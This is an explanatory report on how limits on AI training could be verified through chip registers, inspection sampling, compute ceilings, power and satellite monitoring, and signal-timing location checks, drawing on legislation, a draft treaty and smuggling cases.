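# Verifying limits on AI from chips, power and data-center monitoring, without access to model weights

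## What is being limited, and what counts as leaving the weights alone

In an agreement to limit AI, companies or governments promise to restrict some part of AI development, for example by training no model above a certain size or by keeping a new model off the market until it passes safety tests. Verification means checking that they keep the promise. Nuclear arms control has relied on such checks for decades, with inspectors visiting sites that states would rather keep closed. Checking AI is difficult because the thing people worry about is a computer file, which its owner has good reasons to keep secret. So people who design checks for AI agreements have mostly focused on the machines that make the file.

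Modern AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. A model's weights are the learned numbers in that arithmetic, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Training sets the weights. The computer feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and goes on to the next example. Inference is the use of the model after training, when the weights stay fixed and only the inputs change. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computing than the original training took.

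The unit of computation in this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. An AI chip is a processor built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in legislation, would take one H100 about 3,200 years. Forty thousand H100s running at 40% of maximum speed would finish in about ten weeks.

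Model weights are far easier to copy than to produce. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies the file gets the result of the whole training run and can run the model on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development halted, adds in its *Summary* of verification methods that no existing defense stops a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing the behavior the developer trained into the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, counts weights and algorithms as AI companies' core intellectual property, valuable to competitors now and perhaps to rival states later, so an inspector who asks for the weights is asking for some of a company's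 most valuable property.

### Why computing is the thing to count

Baker and colleagues point out that testing only the products companies sell, without examining the machines, would miss every model that a developer keeps for internal use. They add that a dishonest developer might recognize the tester and provide a less dangerous model.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to base verification on computing power. First, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) cannot do without it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, computing hardware is detectable because it fills large buildings. Third, it is excludable, meaning that people can be denied chips in a way they cannot be denied ideas. Fourth, computing power is quantifiable. Fifth, production is concentrated, with one company,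 TSMC, manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion by elimination. Electricity has too many other uses for anyone to account for all of it, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that nobody could be sure of having found them all. Most of this seems right, and most of it concerns facts that will change slowly, such as the size of buildings. But the rest of the argument depends on the claim that frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing, which describes how developers build their best models at present.

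### FLOP thresholds in law

The US executive order on AI of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report to the government any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered clusters, meaning groups of networked machines in one data center, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Companies had to report who held the weights and how they protected them, but did not have to hand over the weights. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

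The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP.

In the United States, the 10^26 threshold is now set by state law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies it to the original training plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other material change by the developer. The legal total therefore covers a model's whole history, and a verifier who watched one training run would see only part of it. New York uses the same figure, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and so does Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only California's law is in force in December 2026; the other two take effect on January 1, 2027,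 according to DLA Piper (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models covered at a handful for now, with analysts projecting about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

None of these rules limits how much computation a developer can use. A developer that crosses the threshold must publish a safety framework and report incidents, among other duties. California's law doesn't require meters or chip counts, so the developer counts its own operations. Self-reporting may be enough for a disclosure law backed by fines, but it would not be enough between rivals who suspect each other of cheating.

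The biological threshold evidently reflects its drafters' view that 10^23 operations on gene sequences could matter as much as 10^26 on ordinary text. If so, a regulator can learn little from the total number of operations without also knowing what the computing was for.

### What people now want to limit

Interest in actual limits grew quickly in 2026. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The letter's premise is that no company or country will slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to do it together. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signatories want the option of slowing down but are not yet asking anyone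 to do so. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints the letter and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the lead lawmakers behind the three state laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed, so the limit is on what AI can do. Federal policy has also moved toward targeting capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 executive order that singles out models by their skill at cyber operations, measured with a classified benchmark. Capability is surely a better target than computation, since people fear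 what AI can do. But chip counts and power meters cannot measure capability, and the tests that do measure it require someone to run the model.

### Shavit's proposal

The first detailed proposal for verification through computing was Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Shavit wanted a government to be able to detect a forbidden training run even if a well-resourced state tried to hide it. The proposal has three parts.

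The first is on the chip, where the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, pauses the work at random moments and saves a copy of whatever portion of the weights is in the chip's memory. The copy stays with the operator, whose chips are being checked. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only those exact numbers could produce, and keeps it for the verifier, who does the checking. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand.

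The operator must also keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate results, and show that the run it describes produces the fingerprinted weights, because a fingerprint alone doesn't show how the weights were trained. The third part is tracking chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up an uncounted stock.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, partly to read the fingerprints and partly to look for tampering. The arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Let *q* be the share of all chips that took part in the forbidden run, and *v* the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot. One inspection catches the run with probability *qv*, and *s* inspections all miss it with probability (1 − *qv*)^*s*. To catch it with probability *p*, the verifier needs

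*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *qv*).

If there are ten million chips as fast as the H100, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP spread over 30 days occupies about 49,000 of them at full speed, so *q*, the share of chips used in the run, is 0.49%. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, *v*, the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one snapshot during it, is 95%. A 90% chance of detection then takes roughly 490 inspections a month, or 6,000 a year. For runs near 10^25 FLOP on chips three times faster, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year, which about 232 inspectors could handle, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

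These numbers make the scheme look practical, but the guarantee covers only runs that go on to about twice the limit, because snapshots from before a run crosses the limit are not evidence of a violation. Shavit also acknowledged that there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or, say, modeling the climate, and that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found one.

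### Leaving the weights alone

A verification method leaves the weights alone if nobody outside the operator reads, copies or runs them. The method may still use facts about the computing that produced the weights, including a fingerprint of the weights that cannot be turned back into them. The definition has to cover schemes like Shavit's, in which the chips handle weights all the time but the inspector is never supposed to get them.

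A sealed computer can re-run part of a declared job to check whether the result matches. Baker and colleagues describe clusters whose security both sides can confirm, built so that a great deal of information can enter and very little can leave. Inside, a machine that the operator does not solely control reads, copies and runs the weights. This still counts as leaving the weights alone if the machine performs only a fixed comparison and outputs "match" or "no match", because no outsider learns anything about the weights or gets to use the model. It does not count if the verifier may put its own questions to the model, however good the seal, because the verifier is then running the model.

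By that standard, confidential evaluations do not count as leaving the weights alone. Baker and colleagues cite a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and OpenMined, which used security features built into chips to keep each side's material private. A strict operator might well refuse the comparison box too, because a seal can fail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that today's confidential computing, the chip feature behind such arrangements, would hold against every state-level attacker. Any finding that relies on re-running work therefore depends on both sides trusting the box.

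A sensor raises the opposite worry. A power meter never accesses the weights file, but its readings depend on what the chip is doing, so enough of them might reveal secrets. The meter should be judged by how much its readings could reveal, whatever its purpose. Suppose it reports one 16-bit number a second. A trillion weights at 16 bits each contain 16 trillion bits, so even if every bit reported revealed a new bit of the weights, extracting them all would take more than 30,000 years. At a million readings a second, it would take less than twelve days. A real sensor would leak much less than this upper bound, but the calculation is enough to show that a slow meter is safe for the weights, while a fast one needs a further argument. Smaller secrets, such as a model's general design, could leak through far less data. An operator may reasonably object to that too, but that objection is separate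 from the risk of losing the weights.

### The argument in four premises

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The verifier must confirm that the *declared* uses of computing, those the operator has reported, comply with the rules, and that there are no large *undeclared* uses, where "large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A declaration can be false, or it can accurately describe a forbidden use. Undeclared work can take place in a data center the verifier knows about or in a hidden one. A cheat will pick the least guarded of these four routes, so strong checks on the other three don't help much.

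In their scheme the operator declares the weights too, through sealed hardware, and the verifier tests the model there. Without that test, the case for verifying a limit on AI has to run like this:

1. The verifier knows of all the relevant chips.
2. The verifier knows how much computing those chips did.
3. The verifier knows what kind of work it was: training, inference or something unrelated to AI.
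4. The amount and kind of computing show what the resulting AI can do.

How much of this an agreement needs depends on its wording. A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP needs only the first three premises, while a ban on AI that can automate AI research needs all four. Under the FLOP limit, the kind of work hardly matters if an operator's chips could not have reached the total in the time available.

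Each premise has known problems. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the security features the scheme requires, and that governments might be unable to find them. Measurements of computing have margins of error, and Baker and colleagues expect that small deployments could go undetected within those margins. MIRI observes that most chips that run AI can also train it, so someone has to check any claim that chips are used only for inference.

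The step from computing to ability differs from the other three claims because better instruments would not settle it. MIRI calls training computing a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Shavit conceded that nobody could yet reliably predict a model's practical abilities from the size of its training run. Shavit's scheme also left out small-scale training and the fine-tuning of existing models, though Shavit granted that both could cause serious harm. Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to use verification to keep any particular ability out of reach indefinitely, because chips get faster and more numerous and algorithms get more efficient. They hope that monitoring the most advanced systems will give everyone else time to prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap.

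## Declared chip inventories and the largest training run they allow

The operator writes the chip inventory, and the verifier checks that the listed chips exist, are the type claimed, and stay at their listed locations. If all of this holds, the verifier can use a short multiplication to calculate the largest training run those chips could have completed in a given time, without access to any weights.

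### Keeping the list

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has unusually detailed rules for declaring chip inventories. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Each member would have 120 days to give the coalition's technical body a register of its AI chip clusters, and would then update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

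With those records, a verifier can check the register much as an accountant checks a bank statement:

chips now = chips at the last update + arrivals − departures − certified destructions.

Every chip arrival should also appear as a departure from another site or a factory, so a false entry needs a matching false entry in someone else's records.

Scrapping is a weak point because nobody looks for a chip that its owner has reported as scrapped. Under the draft, a broken chip therefore counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and the owner may not salvage or resell the parts without permission. Shavit proposes that the authorities investigate any owner who loses a large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition.

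Chip records start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, few enough for inspectors to watch them all. Tracking gets harder after that because more companies cut up and package the finished silicon wafers. Shavit proposes a chain of custody in which the last holder of a missing wafer or chip is responsible for it. The chain ends when the chip reaches its final owner and its number goes into a shared directory. Scher and colleagues would track the chips' high-speed memory as well as the processors through testing, packaging and assembly. These measures don't cover the millions of AI chips that companies sold before anyone kept central records, and an operator might leave some of those out of its declared inventory.

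### Checking that the chips are there

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech routine that is technically feasible today. Countries report their data centers, inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras watch the site between visits. In Shavit's version, the inspector reads the chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, and checks it against the list. A match also confirms that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. An operator who doesn't want foreign inspectors on site could remove the storage drives and anything else sensitive from the chosen servers, then send the servers to a neutral site.

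An American criminal case suggests that inspectors should read the serial number from the chip itself, preferably while it is running. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three people over AI servers that allegedly went to China in breach of export controls. In August 2025 the compliance team of the manufacturer, Super Micro, counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already left for China and that the inspectors saw dummies that didn't work. If so, the inspectors may have counted correctly without detecting that the real servers were gone. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the indictment also describes a recording from that December in which a broker and others use a hair dryer to swap serial-number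 stickers just before a government inspection. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that the broker has pleaded guilty and that a Super Micro co-founder denies the charges. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

An inspector could detect dummies like these by asking the operator to switch the chip on, reading its number electronically and timing a short calculation. The timing could also reveal a chip that is faster than the register claims. A chip that runs three times faster than declared adds as much undeclared computing as two hidden chips of the declared speed. But an operator could slow a fast chip down for the test, so inspectors would still want to look at the hardware.

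Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened a rack or door, and a camera shows whether anyone has carried equipment out. Scher and Thiergart think continuous monitoring may be necessary if routine visits would be too rare to catch an operator moving chips and using them elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a precedent. It runs over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. The draft by Scher and colleagues also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Seals and cameras don't access the data on the chips, so they leave the model weights about as secure as before, provided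 the cameras can't see any screens.

### The ceiling

Once the verifier trusts the list, the compute ceiling follows from four numbers:

FLOP ≤ chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds.

The peak is the fastest rate the chip's design allows, and utilization is the share of that rate the chip achieves. If a site has several types of chip, the verifier calculates the figure for each type and adds the results.

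Take a site with 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, over 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed the site could perform

10^4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 40% utilization the figure is 3.1 × 10^25.

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of full speed is a sensible guess at what an operator would get. An operator with better engineers might exceed that, so a verifier can rule out only runs larger than the chips could complete at full speed. Electricity meters may allow the verifier to replace the guess with a measurement.

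The peak also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training, so the ceiling doubles. Newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which are faster still.

| Arithmetic on 10,000 H100s | Utilization | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
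|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 289 |
| 16-bit | 100% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 116 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 145 |
| 8-bit | 100% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 58 |

Depending on the assumptions, the same chips could have performed a third of 10^26 FLOP or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP over the same 90 days. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a verifier would have to report that a violation was unlikely but possible.

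The length of the period matters just as much, because a developer can save the weights, stop, and carry on months later. A site that could not have reached the limit in one quarter may reach it over several. Solving the formula for the number of chips an operator would need is often more useful. Reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 1,600 H100s running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so an operator with fewer could not have done it in that time, however good its engineers were.

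In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues count operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the plain total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to 8 bits. They measure chips in "H100-equivalents", which depend on operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. An H100 scores about the same at 8 bits as at 16, since it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. A verifier who multiplied a registered 10,000 H100-equivalents by the H100's 16-bit speed would therefore get only half the maximum speed at 8 bits.

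### How many chips to check

If a declared chip goes missing, the upper limit on the size of a training run calculated from the whole inventory still holds, because it already counts that chip. But the chip may be running somewhere without cameras or meters, so the verifier needs to know how many declared chips could be missing.

Suppose a share *m* of the declared chips is missing, and the inspector checks *n* chips picked from the list at random. By the same reasoning as in Shavit's inspections, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is

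1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

If 1% of the chips on the list are missing, 300 random checks find at least one missing chip with about 95% probability, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If 0.1% are missing, it takes about 3,000 checks. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/*m* checks, where *m* is the fraction of chips missing. This number is nearly the same for a list of 100,000 chips as for a list of ten million.

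The small number of checks is a bit misleading, because one percent is 100 chips on a list of 10,000 but 100,000 chips on a list of ten million. Those 100,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% utilization. So the verifier should first decide how many missing chips would be dangerous. If the list has *C* chips and the dangerous number is *K*, the verifier needs about 3*C*/*K* checks. With ten million chips on the list, detecting the loss of 10,000 takes 3,000 checks, and detecting the loss of 100 takes 300,000. Shavit assumes that an inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 300,000 checks would occupy up to 300 inspectors for a year.

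Shavit also worries that a government could make several companies each contribute a small share of their chips to one secret training run, which an audit of any single company might well miss. The remedy is to sample from everyone's chips as if they belonged to one owner, which requires many more checks.

The formula also assumes that the inspector notices when a dummy has replaced a missing chip. If half of all dummies pass inspection, the verifier needs 600 checks instead of 300, and if they all pass, no number is enough. The formula further assumes that the operator doesn't know in advance which chips the inspector will pick and can't move chips to the next site before the inspectors arrive. The seals and the 14 days' notice for transfers would help prevent such moves.

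If clerks have made honest mistakes in 0.1% of the entries, 300 checks will turn up at least one error about a quarter of the time. A single mismatch should therefore start an inquiry, but it isn't proof of cheating. If all 300 checks find no problem, the verifier can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the listed chips are missing, though on a long list that could still be a lot of chips.

### The limits in the draft treaty

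Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in the American state laws. They would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, submit the training code for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

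Along with these limits, any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if they work on a job together, or if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

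The chip rule and the training limits are connected because the number of chips in a cluster affects how quickly it reaches each limit. Scher and colleagues calculate the time needed for 10^22 and 10^24 operations, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. The last column extends their figures to 10^26.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
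| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could take a week to do a training run that requires approval, but a run large enough to be banned would take two years. Scher and colleagues call the two-year run "somewhat impractical", which seems fair. They admit that a threshold of 16 chips will be hard to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find, and they think it might have to fall to eight.

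Scher and colleagues set the limits this low mainly because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, so they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They also want a margin for better algorithms, which let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computing. They therefore put the ban a little below the amount of computing used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

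The lower limit for existing models has a more practical explanation. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. No treaty can recall those weights, but Scher and colleagues think it could still stop people from making large changes to the models, because such changes take a lot of computing.

Whether a government would accept a limit of 10^24 FLOP depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks the next few models are. Companies had already exceeded that level in dozens of training runs without disaster, and a government that isn't much worried about superintelligence will see little reason to return to it. Scher and colleagues reply that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large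 warships.

Low limits also make a count less useful. A hundred undeclared chips would matter little under a limit of 10^26, but they could pass 10^24 in four months, and detecting that a hundred chips are missing from a list of ten million takes those 300,000 checks. Almost any large data center could exceed the 10^24 limit within a day or two, even if all its chips were declared.

### A large site that declares only inference

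Suppose an operator declares a site with 100,000 H100s and claims the site only runs existing models for customers, which the draft treaty would allow. Inspectors visit and find every chip in their sample present and working, and the seals intact.

The verifier knows that the site did not complete a run of more than about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the past 90 days, because the chips could not have done it even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic. This holds even if the operator has lied about the work. But it doesn't show that the site stayed under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which is sixteen times lower. The operator could have spent two weeks of the quarter on a forbidden run and the rest on customers, with the same chips and serial numbers in the same racks throughout. A chip count can't detect such a run, which Baker and colleagues would classify as undeclared work in a known data center.

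The verifier can still use the count to work out how much of the site's work the operator needs to explain. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting where the operator keeps a record of its jobs and the verifier confirms that the record is accurate. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are left over for a violation. This site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Under the treaty's assumptions about speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours, or 13% of the total. The verifier would therefore have to confirm that at least 87% of the site's time went on something else, which is a lot of checking but may be feasible.

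A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.13% of the site's total. To rule out such a run by accounting alone, the verifier would have to confirm how 99.87% of the site's chip-hours were used. Repairs, crashed jobs and idle machines could easily take up more than the remaining 0.13%.

Small sites are much easier to verify. Under a limit of 10^26, a verifier can use the chip count alone to clear a site for the year if it has fewer than 1,600 H100s. Keeping every site small may not be enough, however, because Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let data centers in different places work together on one training run. The verifier would then have to add up all the chips an operator controls, and perhaps all the chips in a country, before clearing anyone.

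Scher and colleagues propose that if the technical body can't get enough assurance about what the chips at a large site are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or some other approved check must confirm that they stay off. Utilization is then zero, so the ceiling on training compute from those chips is also zero.

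## Undeclared chips and the location of computing

The compute ceiling covers only declared chips. If an operator keeps 20,000 more in an unreported building, the verifier can get every figure for the declared sites right and still miss a forbidden training run.

A verifier can look for undeclared chips by searching for hidden data centers or by tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart would do both but think tracking chips is more reliable. Hidden data centers may be hard to spot, especially small ones that share a training run, whereas the chips all come from a few factories.

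### How much power a hidden site needs

A large data center is hard to hide mainly because of the electricity it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents continuously draws about 1 megawatt. Larger sites need power roughly in proportion. The training times below again use the draft treaty's assumptions.

| H100s | Continuous power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
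|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a site built with them would draw less power for the same computing.

A site with 100,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes, and few buildings of any kind resemble it. There are more candidates at 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. An intelligence agency could still work through a list of that length. A 1-megawatt site resembles somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 other data centers, and large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses use comparable amounts of power. A site with 1,000 chips has no power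 signature that an outsider could recognize.

How much this matters depends on the compute limit. On the same assumptions, completing 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 3,200 H100s drawing a little over 3 megawatts, which is possible but awkward to hide. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a site too small to stand out could complete a banned run in under two weeks.

### What outsiders can see

Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a meter across. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says satellite images could reveal specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. This should work best on large, purpose-built sites. A thousand chips fill about thirty racks, which fit in one large room of an existing building, so a photograph of the roof may show nothing unusual.

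Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to get rid of. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for this reason, but they note that an operator could hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water. A 1-megawatt site gives off about as much heat as any other building that uses a megawatt, so infrared images probably stop being useful at about the same site size as power readings.

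Grid records can expose a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a factory. The verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation or a spy to get these records. An operator can avoid this check by generating its own power, and *How to Catch a GPU* warns that this may become normal for data centers, in which case a private generator would arouse little suspicion. Wasil and colleagues mention that an operator could also put the data center inside a power plant.

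The methods work better together, since a site disguised against one may still be detected by another. Baker and colleagues propose adding records from the companies that supply data-center equipment, along with news reports and social media posts about construction. This evidence gives inspectors a reason to visit a building but does not prove that it contains AI chips, so much of its value depends on whether the agreement lets them into undeclared sites.

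### Following the chips

The verifier can compare the total number of chips in factory records with the number in the register. Suppose factories have made ten million AI chips and owners have declared 9.8 million. The other 200,000 could be sitting in warehouses or running in a hidden site, and the verifier can't tell which from the totals. If they were all as fast as H100s and worked together, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

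Customs records may show where the missing chips went. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for countries that import far more chips than their declared sites need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research by Ramli that uses existing customs data to identify the intermediary countries used to evade chip controls. Small shipments are harder to notice, and 1,000 chips fill only about 125 servers. Chips that a country makes for itself don't appear in customs records.

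Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude that nobody could follow the sales paperwork for every Nvidia chip, because the chips reach customers through server builders, a few large distributors, and many small resellers around the world. They add that documents are easy to forge. They rate document checks as having low effectiveness on their own, useful mainly for confirming that American companies aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

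Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips get past existing controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking chips, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. That is $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, a plausible price for the best chips sold in complete servers. The 2,107 servers in the Super Micro case would account for about 17,000 chips if each held the usual eight. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

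If the 140,000 chips were all comparable to H100s and in one place, they would draw about 140 megawatts and reach 10^26 FLOP in just over eight days. They are probably scattered among many owners, which makes them harder to find and harder to use for a single run.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the manufacturer TSMC. If this is true, TSMC's factory records could have shown the correct number of chips but the wrong owner.

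These estimates concern breaches of American export controls, not of a treaty. If China joined an agreement, a Chinese company could comply by declaring its smuggled chips. It might hesitate to admit how it got them, so an amnesty for past purchases would probably make the register more complete.

Without such declarations, chips sold before an agreement will be a problem for years. As factories produce more chips, the old ones will make up a smaller share of the world's computing, but that doesn't reduce the risk under a fixed FLOP limit. A thousand undeclared H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP just as quickly whether the world has ten million chips or a hundred million. The risk falls only as the old chips break or their owners declare them.

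### Timing a signal

Location checks avoid some of these problems by querying the chip itself, without involving model weights. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a stored secret key and sends it back, while the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance.

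Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the whole exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has *t*/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so

distance ≤ 200 km × *t*/2.

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment takes time to respond. A cautious verifier might use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, in case part of the route was by radio, which would raise the bound to 1,500 km.

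Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China, but it could still be in Singapore or parts of Indonesia. Beijing is more than 4,000 km away, so a reply from there would take longer than 10 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

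With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *The Chip Security Act*, from FAI, a think tank that supports tracking, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Either level of accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell neighboring data centers apart. For chips near a border, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also using data about the network the signal passes through.

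The method is cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an estimate by Brass and Aarne that it would cost less than $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmark servers. Good accuracy worldwide might take more servers, though AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* puts the number below 500.

The main weakness of this method is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location by having another machine in the permitted place answer for it. The timing shows how far away the key is, so it gives the chip's location only if the key is still inside the chip.

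A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald accept that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in warehouses. An agreement would have to treat a long period without a response as a reason to investigate, because otherwise an owner could hide a chip by unplugging it from the internet.

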